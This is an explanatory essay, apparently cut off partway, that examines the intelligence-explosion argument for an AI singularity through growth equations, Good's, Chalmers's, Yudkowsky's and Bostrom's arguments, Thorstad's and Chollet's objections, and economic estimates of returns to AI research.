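# Is the singularity a nonlinear transition? The intelligence explosion argument and what analogies from complex systems can show

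## What "singularity" means and what a nonlinear process is

In discussions of artificial intelligence, the singularity is a hypothetical point after which AI advances so fast that people can no longer understand or control what follows. The usual proposed route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI. If that loop compresses years of advances into months or less, the result is an intelligence explosion. Many writers treat the two terms as synonyms, though "singularity" has at least nine meanings in the literature. Supporters often call the event a nonlinear transition and compare it with chain reactions, phase transitions and the accelerating growth of populations and cities. In mathematics, "nonlinear" has an exact meaning that is weaker than everyday use suggests.

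Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, placed the singularity at three different points within eighteen months. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity had "passed the event horizon", which *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) explained as the point where AI begins to improve itself. In July 2026 he told a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) similarly defined the singularity as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. By December he described humanity as "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) defined the singularity as a point where AI escapes human control and comprehension, and added that it has no agreed measurable threshold. Under these two definitions, Altman's July and December statements could both be true, since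 AI might already help to improve itself while people still understand it.

### From one conversation to nine definitions

The word "singularity" is older than the AI industry. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used it in *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir of his late friend, in a single sentence recalling a conversation about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster. The change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

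That sentence mentions neither thinking machines nor a feedback loop. It is also Ulam's paraphrase, and in a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) called the first draft "written in haste" and still uncorrected. We therefore shouldn't infer much from the exact wording, though the word "essential" is suggestive. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value, which fits the idea of a breakdown of prediction better than the idea of a curve climbing to infinity. Von Neumann's authority doesn't make the remark evidence either. Ulam remembered him as a superb forecaster of the Second World War who then wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately afterwards.

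Half a century later, the word had so many senses that Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, listed nine, with their proponents, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). One is accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster and changes the economy and society with it. Its best-known advocate is the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Another sense is the intelligence explosion, which, unlike accelerating change, requires AI to improve itself. It goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at everything intellectual would also be better at designing machines.

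In Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, by contrast, "singularity" largely means a point beyond which we cannot predict the future from present knowledge. Other writers on Sandberg's list mean a phase transition, a shift to a new form of organisation. Biological precedents include single cells joining into organisms with shared control. In the AI version, artificial minds would succeed humanity. Others mean infinite growth, in which the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date. The list also includes the "inflexion point", the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, which is close to the opposite of what most people now mean by "singularity".

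Infinite growth is the most troublesome meaning of "singularity". Sandberg noted that few people, if any, find it plausible, yet the word has led some critics to assume that the whole idea depends on infinite growth and to dismiss it as unphysical. Formal work does use the infinite version. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, define a singularity chiefly as capability reaching infinity in finite time, and they distinguish this from growth that is faster than exponential but finite on every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses a similar definition but expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Modellers expect such an equation to fit for a while and then fail before the date when it reaches infinity. Sandberg compares this to gravity, where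 the equations of Newton and Einstein also contain infinities, and physicists interpret them as marking where the theory stops applying. An infinity in a growth model likewise suggests that something missing from the model will take over, but it doesn't identify what that is.

Mixing the senses of "singularity" weakens arguments. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and an advocate of the intelligence explosion, sorted singularity thinking into three schools: accelerating change, unpredictability and the intelligence explosion. Their strong versions conflict, although their modest versions support one another. For example, someone who forecasts the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer-chip capacity, assumes that the future is predictable, which the unpredictability school denies. The forecast also assumes that smarter-than-human AI won't change the pace of progress,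 which the explosion school denies. A long, smooth exponential trend is therefore evidence for accelerating change and, if anything, evidence against the other two kinds of singularity.

### Four steps that need separate evidence

The claim that AI is heading for a singularity usually runs several of these senses together. It has four steps:

1. AI feeds back into AI research.
2. The feedback is strong enough to accelerate progress.
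3. The acceleration is abrupt.
4. Nobody can predict its outcome.

The philosopher David Thorstad divides the idea in a similar way in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), asking which quantity is supposed to grow, whether its growth accelerates, and whether that growth lasts long enough to produce a break in human history. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines have a general intelligence that can grow, and directs most of the criticism at the claims about its growth.

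An argument that goes from AI helping to build AI to an unknowable future also has to show that the feedback is strong and that the change is abrupt, and each step needs its own evidence. Records of AI systems writing code and running experiments can show that the feedback exists, but not how strong it is. Its strength depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next and on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. Abruptness depends on calendar time, since the same curve can unfold over forty years or four months. Even a fast process may have a predictable outcome. For example, engineers who set off a demolition charge know fairly well what will be left standing.

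### Positive feedback and the growth equation

Positive feedback is a loop in which an increase in some quantity causes a further increase in it. For example, when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, the speaker's sound enters the microphone, comes out louder, and goes in again. "Positive" describes the direction of the effect, not its size.

The simplest equation for such a loop is

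dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is AI capability, or how efficiently AI uses computing power, and dA/dt is the rate at which A changes over time. The constant k sets the pace. The growth exponent, p, measures how strongly the current level of A affects its further growth. Jafari and colleagues also use p, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r, which in other work on AI progress stands for the returns to research effort.

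If p is 0, A grows at a constant rate and there is no feedback. For any p above 0, a larger A grows faster, so the loop is positive. What the loop then does depends on how large p is. Set k to 1 and let A start at 1. Dividing both sides by A^p and integrating gives, for every p except 1,

A = [1 + (1 − p)t]^(1/(1 − p))

When p is exactly 1, the solution is e^t. Three values of p show the range:

| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
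|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | (1 + t/2)² | e^t | 1/(1 − t) |
| A at t = 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| A at t = 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| A at t = 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| A at t = 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| A at t = 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | no solution |

All three columns describe positive feedback, but they differ in the percentage growth rate, which is dA/dt divided by A, or A^(p − 1). With p at 0.5, that rate falls as A grows, and by the time A has quadrupled it is half what it was at the start. With p at 1, the rate stays constant. With p at 2, the rate doubles every time A doubles, and A reaches infinity at t = 1. Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising. In this equation, any p above 1 makes A infinite at a finite date, although some other equations give super-exponential growth that stays finite at every date.

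The three curves can be hard to tell apart from early data. At t = 0.5, halfway to the time when the p = 2 curve becomes infinite, the values of A are 1.56, 1.65 and 2, and noisy measurements could easily fail to separate them.

Thorstad points out that "accelerate" is also ambiguous here. All three processes accelerate in absolute terms, because each unit of time adds more to A than the one before. Only the p = 2 process accelerates in relative terms, which is how people normally quote growth rates. Thorstad thinks that even sustained exponential growth is a strong assumption, and that it is often too slow for an intelligence explosion.

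Models of explosive growth are also easy to write down. Sandberg's survey found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth, and concluded that the abundance of explosive models is unsurprising. The important question is whether models that closely match reality behave this way, which algebra cannot show.

### What "nonlinear" leaves open

In these equations, growth is linear when its rate of change is proportional to its current state, so doubling A doubles dA/dt. This is the case p = 1. Exponential growth, which people often treat as the model of nonlinear change, therefore comes from a linear equation, even though its curve bends when plotted against time. The other two columns in the table come from nonlinear equations, and one of them, p = 0.5, grows more slowly than the exponential.

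Whether a process is nonlinear does not determine its speed either, because speed depends on k as well as p. Thorstad calculates that something growing exponentially at 2 percent a year needs almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Something that doubles every two years needs twenty. If k is 0.01 per year in the p = 2 equation, A still reaches infinity after a century, but it grows by only 25 percent in the first twenty years and takes fifty years to double. The linear process that doubles every two years is far ahead of this nonlinear process for decades, even though the nonlinear one has a singularity.

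Abruptness comes apart from nonlinearity just as easily. The standard example is the logistic equation,

dA/dt = A(1 − A/K)

where K is a ceiling. Multiplying out the bracket gives a term in A², so the equation is nonlinear. Sandberg uses a version of it for knowledge in a universe that holds only a finite number of useful facts, where each discovery leaves fewer to find. Let K be 1,000 and start A at 1. At t = 1 the logistic curve stands at 2.71 and the plain exponential at 2.72. At t = 5 they stand at 129 and 148, and at t = 10 at 957 and 22,000. The logistic curve climbs fastest when A passes 500, half the ceiling, a little before t = 7. That midpoint is the "inflexion point" which some of the writers on Sandberg's list call the singularity. The whole curve is a smooth S, with no jump anywhere.

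A process without feedback can also look sudden because of what observers are able to notice. Sandberg formalises a suggestion of Yudkowsky's in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line while human intelligence stays constant. Observers barely notice differences between machines far below the human level, and the human range is narrow, so they see almost no progress for years and then see machines go from apparently stupid to better than everyone in a short time.

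The value of p also depends on the scale used to measure A. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially, so their progress has p = 1 on the strength scale and p = 0 on the Elo scale. Whether A reaches infinity depends less on the scale. If A becomes infinite at t = 1, so does its logarithm.

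## The argument that self-improving AI leads to an explosion

Most versions of the argument go back to I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. His better-known version, from 1965, takes three sentences. Written out as steps, with one that Good left unstated, it runs:

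1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. *Hidden premise:* each improvement makes the next one at least comparably achievable.
5. There would therefore be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

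Good called the conclusion unquestionable. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, he also said it was "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but this doesn't count against the argument, which only concerns what would happen once the machine exists.

Good's stated steps support one round of improvement. As the philosopher Chalmers (2010) explains in *The Singularity*, if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design a machine better than itself. Similar reasoning applies to the new machine, and to the one after that. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left this repetition implicit.

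Each machine can design a better one without causing an explosion, because the improvements can shrink. Chalmers considers a sequence in which a 10 percent increase in intelligence yields a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Those gains compound to no more than about 21 percent, however many generations there are. If every generation gains 10 percent instead, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. The argument needs its hidden premise to rule out the first case, and Chalmers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom each tried to supply that premise.

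### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers's version of the hidden premise, the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He uses it to argue from AI more intelligent than any human to superintelligence, which he defines as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

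Chalmers only needs the thesis to hold for one kind of system, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. Programming ability could replace intelligence in the argument, if better programmers can create still better programmers and if other abilities increase along with programming ability. The argument also requires that nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers thinks the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen is a lack of motivation or a deliberate effort to prevent it.

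The thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take about half a century at one year each, or about four years at one month each. Chalmers treats speed separately, describing a "speed explosion" in which AI designs the processors it runs on and each design cycle takes half as long as the last. He stipulates only that the step to superintelligence happens "within decades", although he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. So even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't establish that years of progress would fit into months.

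Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin. He observes that the difference between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but the difference in what they designed was huge, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Few sceptics deny that returns can be high early on. Thorstad also thinks the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing computers, and Turing's machines may have had no design ability at all. Both objections seem right. The example shows that a gifted designer can matter enormously, but it doesn't show that each generation of designers will produce a proportionately better one.

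### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the hidden premise as a question about return on investment. An AI can use its thinking to improve its thinking, so the result depends on how much improvement it gets back each time. Yudkowsky represents this return with a single number, k, borrowed from nuclear reactor physics, and describes three outcomes.

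If k is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". On many computing tasks, the gain grows only with the logarithm of the effort. Suppose an AI puts in 1,000 units of work and gains log(1,000), or 6.908. If it adds that gain to its effort, the next round gives 6.915, and so does every later round. If k is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion", with steady exponential growth like that of the world economy, in which no single AI makes much difference. An "intelligence explosion" requires k far above 1 and quick reinvestment, so that the AI can improve itself without waiting for new chip factories.

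Yudkowsky's historical evidence on k is mixed. Exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only linear gains in Elo rating. Better software helped much more. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700, while a later program reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. Scientific papers double in number roughly every 27 years, but Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concludes that no single law covers all these cases. Each describes the return on a particular kind of investment, and simply choosing one as the model for AI does not establish the value of k for AI.

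Yudkowsky's own case for an explosion rests mainly on human evolution. If improvements to the brain had become sharply harder to find, each step should have taken much longer than the one before. But *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*. These improvements came from natural selection, an outside process of blind trial and error whose pressure on the brain Yudkowsky treats as roughly constant. A mind that improves itself would get better at finding improvements as it became smarter, so its progress should accelerate. He adds that psychology has found human thinking to be poorly designed in many ways, which suggests that minds much smarter than ours are possible.

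This is better evidence than the Turing example because it covers a long series of improvements. It's still indirect, and Yudkowsky lists several of the complications. Selection for intelligence was probably getting stronger during that period, so steady gains may have required growing effort. What is hard for evolution is almost certainly different from what is hard for an engineer. And we could only observe a planet on which intelligence evolved, which may make the process look easier than it usually is.

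### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom, a philosopher, made the hidden premise explicit with a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power (O) is the amount of design effort going into a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance (R) is the effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. The system's intelligence (I) therefore grows at the rate dI/dt = O/R. At first, human engineers supply the effort. Once the system does most of the design work itself, Bostrom supposes that O rises in proportion to I. The outcome then depends on R, as Ben Hoffman shows in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*.

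To keep the arithmetic simple, let O equal I, start I at 1, and measure time in years. If recalcitrance is constant at 1, then

dI/dt = I/1 = I

and I = e^t, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so that R = I, then

dI/dt = I/I = 1

and I = 1 + t, which is a straight line.

| Years | I, with constant recalcitrance | I, with recalcitrance rising in proportion to I |
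|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 5 | 148 | 6 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 11 |

After ten years, the system in the right-hand column is eleven times as intelligent as it was at the start, and it puts eleven times as much effort into improving itself. But each further unit of intelligence also takes eleven times as much effort, so the system still gains one unit a year. It meets Good's description because it designs better versions of itself without end, but its progress never accelerates.

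If recalcitrance R is proportional to I^q, where I is intelligence, then the exponent in the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p is p = 1 − q. Constant recalcitrance gives p = 1, and recalcitrance that rises in proportion to intelligence gives p = 0. Any positive q makes growth slower than exponential, and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Yudkowsky's reading of human evolution, in which steady effort brought steady gains, corresponds to constant recalcitrance or to a case slightly more favorable to growth.

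Bostrom's explosive scenario assumes that recalcitrance, R, falls as the system's intelligence, I, rises, with R = 1/I. In Thorstad's summary, intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Those figures follow if human effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months and the system initially contributes as much effort as the humans do. The equation is then dI/dt = cI(1 + I), where c = (ln 2)/18 per month.

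Bostrom justifies the assumption with Moore's law. If computers double in capacity every 18 months while the effort put into them stays roughly constant, then the effort needed for each unit of capacity must be falling at the rate the formula requires. Thorstad replies that the effort did not stay constant and that capacity is not the same as intelligence.

Thorstad's complaint about effort is weaker than it looks. Economists estimate that the research effort needed to double chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Thorstad infers that recalcitrance rose. But recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula is the effort per unit, and a doubling adds far more units when chips are already powerful. If capacity doubled every two years over that period, it rose about three-millionfold, so the effort per unit of capacity fell more than a hundred-thousandfold. Had intelligence risen in proportion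 to capacity, the formula would still give faster-than-exponential growth. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on his other complaint, that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware capacity.

### Thorstad's five objections

That complaint is one of five reasons Thorstad gives for doubting the growth that an intelligence explosion needs. He starts with the burden of proof. The hypothesis requires exponential or faster growth to continue until machines exceed people by about as much as people exceed mice. Thorstad considers this extraordinary, so he starts with a low probability and asks for stronger evidence than a few suggestive considerations or a demonstration that such growth is possible. This seems a fair standard for the full claim, although it isn't evidence of how AI will actually grow. More modest claims need less evidence. For example, a tenfold rise in the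 pace of AI progress that lasted two years would be historic, but it wouldn't require growth over many orders of magnitude.

Good ideas also get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

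This is his best-supported objection, but it can't settle the matter alone. In his examples, people had to supply the extra researchers or money from outside. With self-improving AI, each success could add to the research effort by making the AI better at research or making it cheaper to run more copies. Progress slows only if the difficulty grows faster than the effort, and finding out which grows faster requires measuring the returns to research.

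Thorstad argues that even a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion, because a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time could shrink to nothing but the remaining tenth could not shrink at all, the algorithm would run only ten times faster. Mining materials, building factories and generating electricity are all hard to speed up a thousandfold. His algorithm example supports the weaker claim that such a bottleneck would limit the acceleration without preventing it, since a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of work into a year.

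Thorstad also points to physical limits, citing the slowdown of Moore's law. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, dense circuits overheat, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. These facts are a problem for any forecast that assumes chips will keep shrinking. They apply less directly to better algorithms, which Yudkowsky expects to matter more than faster hardware.

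The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear improvements in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

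How much this proves depends on the scale, since Elo ratings are logarithmic. Chalmers admits that his own argument also depends on the scale. If it works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as the logarithm. Neither side can settle the question by choosing a convenient scale, so the argument needs a measure that tracks the ability to make better AI. Thorstad is right that supporters have to provide it. Chess ratings don't measure that ability, so they are weak evidence for his side too.

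### Self-improving systems that have not exploded

François Chollet, creator of the machine-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that we needn't speculate about self-improving systems, because they are all around us. Better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, a larger empire has more military power to expand with, and people with more money can make more money. None of these loops has grown without limit. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

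Chollet's main example is science, which he considers possibly the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Scientific knowledge produces better instruments, computers and methods, and these produce more knowledge. But he argued that physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, and that medicine had improved roughly linearly for decades. He had made a similar observation about his own field in an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming*. His explanation is that no system exists in isolation, and he told the AI Podcast that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. As scientific knowledge grows, for example, researchers have to train longer and specialise more narrowly.

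If Chollet is right that scientific progress has been linear, the history of science is stronger evidence against the explosion argument than it first appears. The scientific workforce and its output of papers grew enormously over the same period, so it took increasing effort to maintain the same rate of progress. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance was rising. But there is no agreed unit of scientific progress, and a judgement that two half-centuries of physics were about equally good can't distinguish linear progress from slow exponential growth.

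Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to slow down a single unified AI, but he gives no data for this. He has a stronger reply to Chollet's general claim that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. He answers that world economic output has grown exponentially for a very long time, because people found ways around one shortage after another. This refutes Chollet's general claim but doesn't support an explosion, because Yudkowsky himself calls exponential growth "combustion".

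He also objects to treating all feedback loops as alike. Chollet's broad sense of "self-improving" covers any process with a positive feedback loop, including the cascade of neutrons in a nuclear weapon. He argues that slow loops tell us little about one that runs at the speed of a computer. His example from AI is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed everything people had learned about the game through centuries of play, books and teaching. This shows that a machine need not repeat the slow history of human learning. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can find out who won a game almost immediately, while an AI that tries to improve AI often has to run a long experiment to find out whether an idea worked.

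Steve Newman, a software engineer, makes a related argument in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. He imagines a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets. It invests $5 million in research that makes production 3 percent more efficient, saving $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than sixteen years to pay for itself. The savings can fund more research, but each dollar invested returns too little to keep the process growing. Newman thinks this explains why no company has come to dominate the world by investing in research, and why teaching future teachers has not led to runaway growth in human ability.

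Newman adds that loops that do take off eventually meet a limit. Smartphone sales grew explosively until around 2015, when most people who wanted a phone had one. An invasive species spreads until it has filled the available territory. He expects AI to follow an S-curve, or more likely a series of them, and lists computing hardware, training data and the growing difficulty of further improvements as possible limits. He doesn't claim to have ruled out an explosion, and he suggests checking for one by comparing the pace of AI progress with the growth of spending on it. If progress continues only because spending grows exponentially, the loop is not sustaining itself.

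### How far away the limit is

Newman also remarks that the Earth still exists in its current form, so no recursive process in billions of years has run completely out of control. But a process can stop well short of infinity and still change almost everything. Yudkowsky calls the mistake of overlooking this "bounded, therefore harmless". He notes that a supernova isn't infinitely hot, but nobody could survive one in a fireproof suit. The speed of light and the supply of matter and energy will eventually limit any AI, but the practical effect of those limits depends on how far above the human level they lie.

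Chalmers thinks the limits on intelligence lie far above the human level. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had happened to stop just short of the best possible mind. Yudkowsky makes a similar point by asking why arguments against superhuman AI don't also show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. In the earlier logistic example, with a ceiling at a thousand times the starting level, growth began to slow only after a 500-fold rise. An eventual limit would therefore do little to reassure people living through such a rise.

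This is a good answer to the argument from ultimate limits but a poor one to the argument from rising difficulty, which critics often make at the same time. In the table above, the system whose recalcitrance rises with its intelligence has no ceiling, yet it gains only one unit a year. Thorstad's fishing pond is an example of rising difficulty, and so is Newman's widget factory, where the loop is weak from the start. To answer them, a supporter has to show that AI stays easy enough to improve for long enough, which doesn't depend on how far away the ceiling is.

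### What experts expect

Experts disagree about this conclusion. Thorstad, citing several surveys, reports that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the singularity hypothesis. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, published forecasts of a narrower possibility, that growth in "effective compute" would become three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute combines the physical computing power behind AI with improvements in how well AI systems use it. The median expert put the chance at 20 percent, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting events in general, put it at 8 percent.

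Both groups thought the supply of physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate greatly. They thought rapid acceleration was most likely in post-training enhancements, which are improvements developers make to a model after its main training. These improvements don't require new factories.

These forecasts measure belief in Good's argument only indirectly. Someone could accept every step and still answer "unlikely" because they think AI won't be doing most of the research by 2029. A threefold acceleration is also much less than an explosion, so these experts would presumably give a full explosion by that date an even lower probability.

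## When returns to research make progress accelerate

Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote that line in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and disagree with it. In their models, the explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or if a scarce input limits self-improvement. Economists already had an equation for how ideas get harder to find. It turns Good's unstated premise into a comparison between two numbers, which researchers have tried to estimate from the history of AI.

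### The research equation

The equation is a version of one from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

In work on AI, A is the quality of the software. One way to measure it is by how little training a model needs to reach a fixed standard. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. On that measure, A rose 700-fold in seven years.

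E is effective research labour, in which one researcher working at double speed counts as two. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up progress at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 41 percent faster.

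The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. If β is 0, a research team of fixed size keeps A growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is 1, the same team's percentage growth rate halves every time A doubles. If β were negative, each discovery would make the next percentage gain easier.

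Jones, an economist, was trying to explain the growth of whole economies. Many earlier models predicted that a larger research effort would make an economy grow permanently faster, and he argued that the records of industrialised countries didn't fit this. In his version, long-run growth depends on things like population growth. The reason is that A can grow at a steady percentage rate only if A^(−β) × E^λ stays constant, which requires

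growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 2, each doubling of research effort eventually brings two doublings of A. If r is 0.5, doubling A takes two doublings of effort. In Jones's model, the extra effort comes from a growing population, and if the number of researchers stops growing, A's percentage growth rate falls toward zero.

### What full automation changes

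Now suppose that AI does all of the research. Better software then means more research labour, and in the simplest case the two are proportional, so E = cA for some constant c. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × (cA)^λ = c^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p again, with c^λ as the constant k and with

p = 1 + λ − β

Growth is faster than exponential when p exceeds 1, which happens when λ exceeds β. As long as β is positive, that is the same as saying that r exceeds 1. Suitable values of λ and β reproduce the three curves from the first section:

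| λ | β | r | p | Growth under full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The percentage rate falls |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | Infinite at a finite date |

When r is above 1, one doubling of research effort produces more than one doubling of A. Under full automation, each doubling of A also doubles research effort. Effort therefore grows faster than the difficulty, and each doubling of A takes less time than the one before.

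Automated research accelerates as long as β is smaller than λ. Thorstad's objection that good ideas get harder to find amounts to the claim that β is above 0, which doesn't rule out acceleration.

The step E = cA also needs a defence. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider two cases. If A measures how efficiently an AI system runs, then doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E is exactly proportional to A. If A measures how efficiently developers can train a system, then doubling A gives them smarter AI researchers, not more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still doubles, but call this assumption "potentially questionable".

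This conclusion depends on the assumption that doubling A doubles effective labour, E. If doubling A raises E by only 74 percent, so that E is proportional to A^0.8, the condition becomes 0.8λ > β, and r has to exceed 1.25 instead of 1. If smarter researchers contribute enough that doubling A more than doubles E, the threshold for r falls below 1.

### Estimates of r

In their 2025 report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined whether better software could set off an explosion without any more chips. Cunningham and colleagues list the report among the studies that found that accumulated ideas alone would not make AI software progress accelerate, so β is above 0. The case for an explosion therefore depends on the extra loop that automation adds, in which better AI supplies more research labour.

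A companion report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimated the probability of different outcomes. They assumed a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate after full automation, along with ranges for the initial speed-up and for how far software could improve. They ran the model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. In about 60 percent of runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20 percent, at least ten years did. These results are only as reliable as the assumptions, and the first figure is close to the 60 percent chance of acceleration that they assumed.

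Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), tried to estimate r from data on computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which an AI system learns by trial and error) and language models. For output, they used existing estimates of how fast software in each field had improved. For research effort, they counted the papers published in each field each year, on the theory that more productive researchers publish more. If the yearly number of papers doubles three times while software quality doubles four times, r is roughly 1.3.

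The researchers had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they assumed steady progress. They used a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values instead of a single best fit. The central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

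The three central estimates above 1 share a method and a weak proxy, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. The proxy, a count of papers in one field, misses ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, language models commonly use "residual connections", a design inspired by work in computer vision.

Ho and Whitfill's second approach measures research effort by OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff, rather than by counting papers. Between 2022 and 2025, the spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and the staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of the research budget, so research effort as a whole grew about 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency of training language models grew about threefold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort puts r at about 0.96, just under the threshold. This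 method leaves out academic research that OpenAI drew on. Academic effort probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise r.

The evidence puts r near 1, with more of it above 1 than below. That is reason to take acceleration seriously, but it comes nowhere near justifying the word "unquestionably". These estimates also come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year. If the computing power available for experiments stopped growing, all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates would fall by two-thirds, to below 1, under one standard assumption about how labour and compute combine.

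### A tenfold speed-up in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues make the most prominent recent case that an intelligence explosion is possible. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the paper isn't independent of their earlier work.

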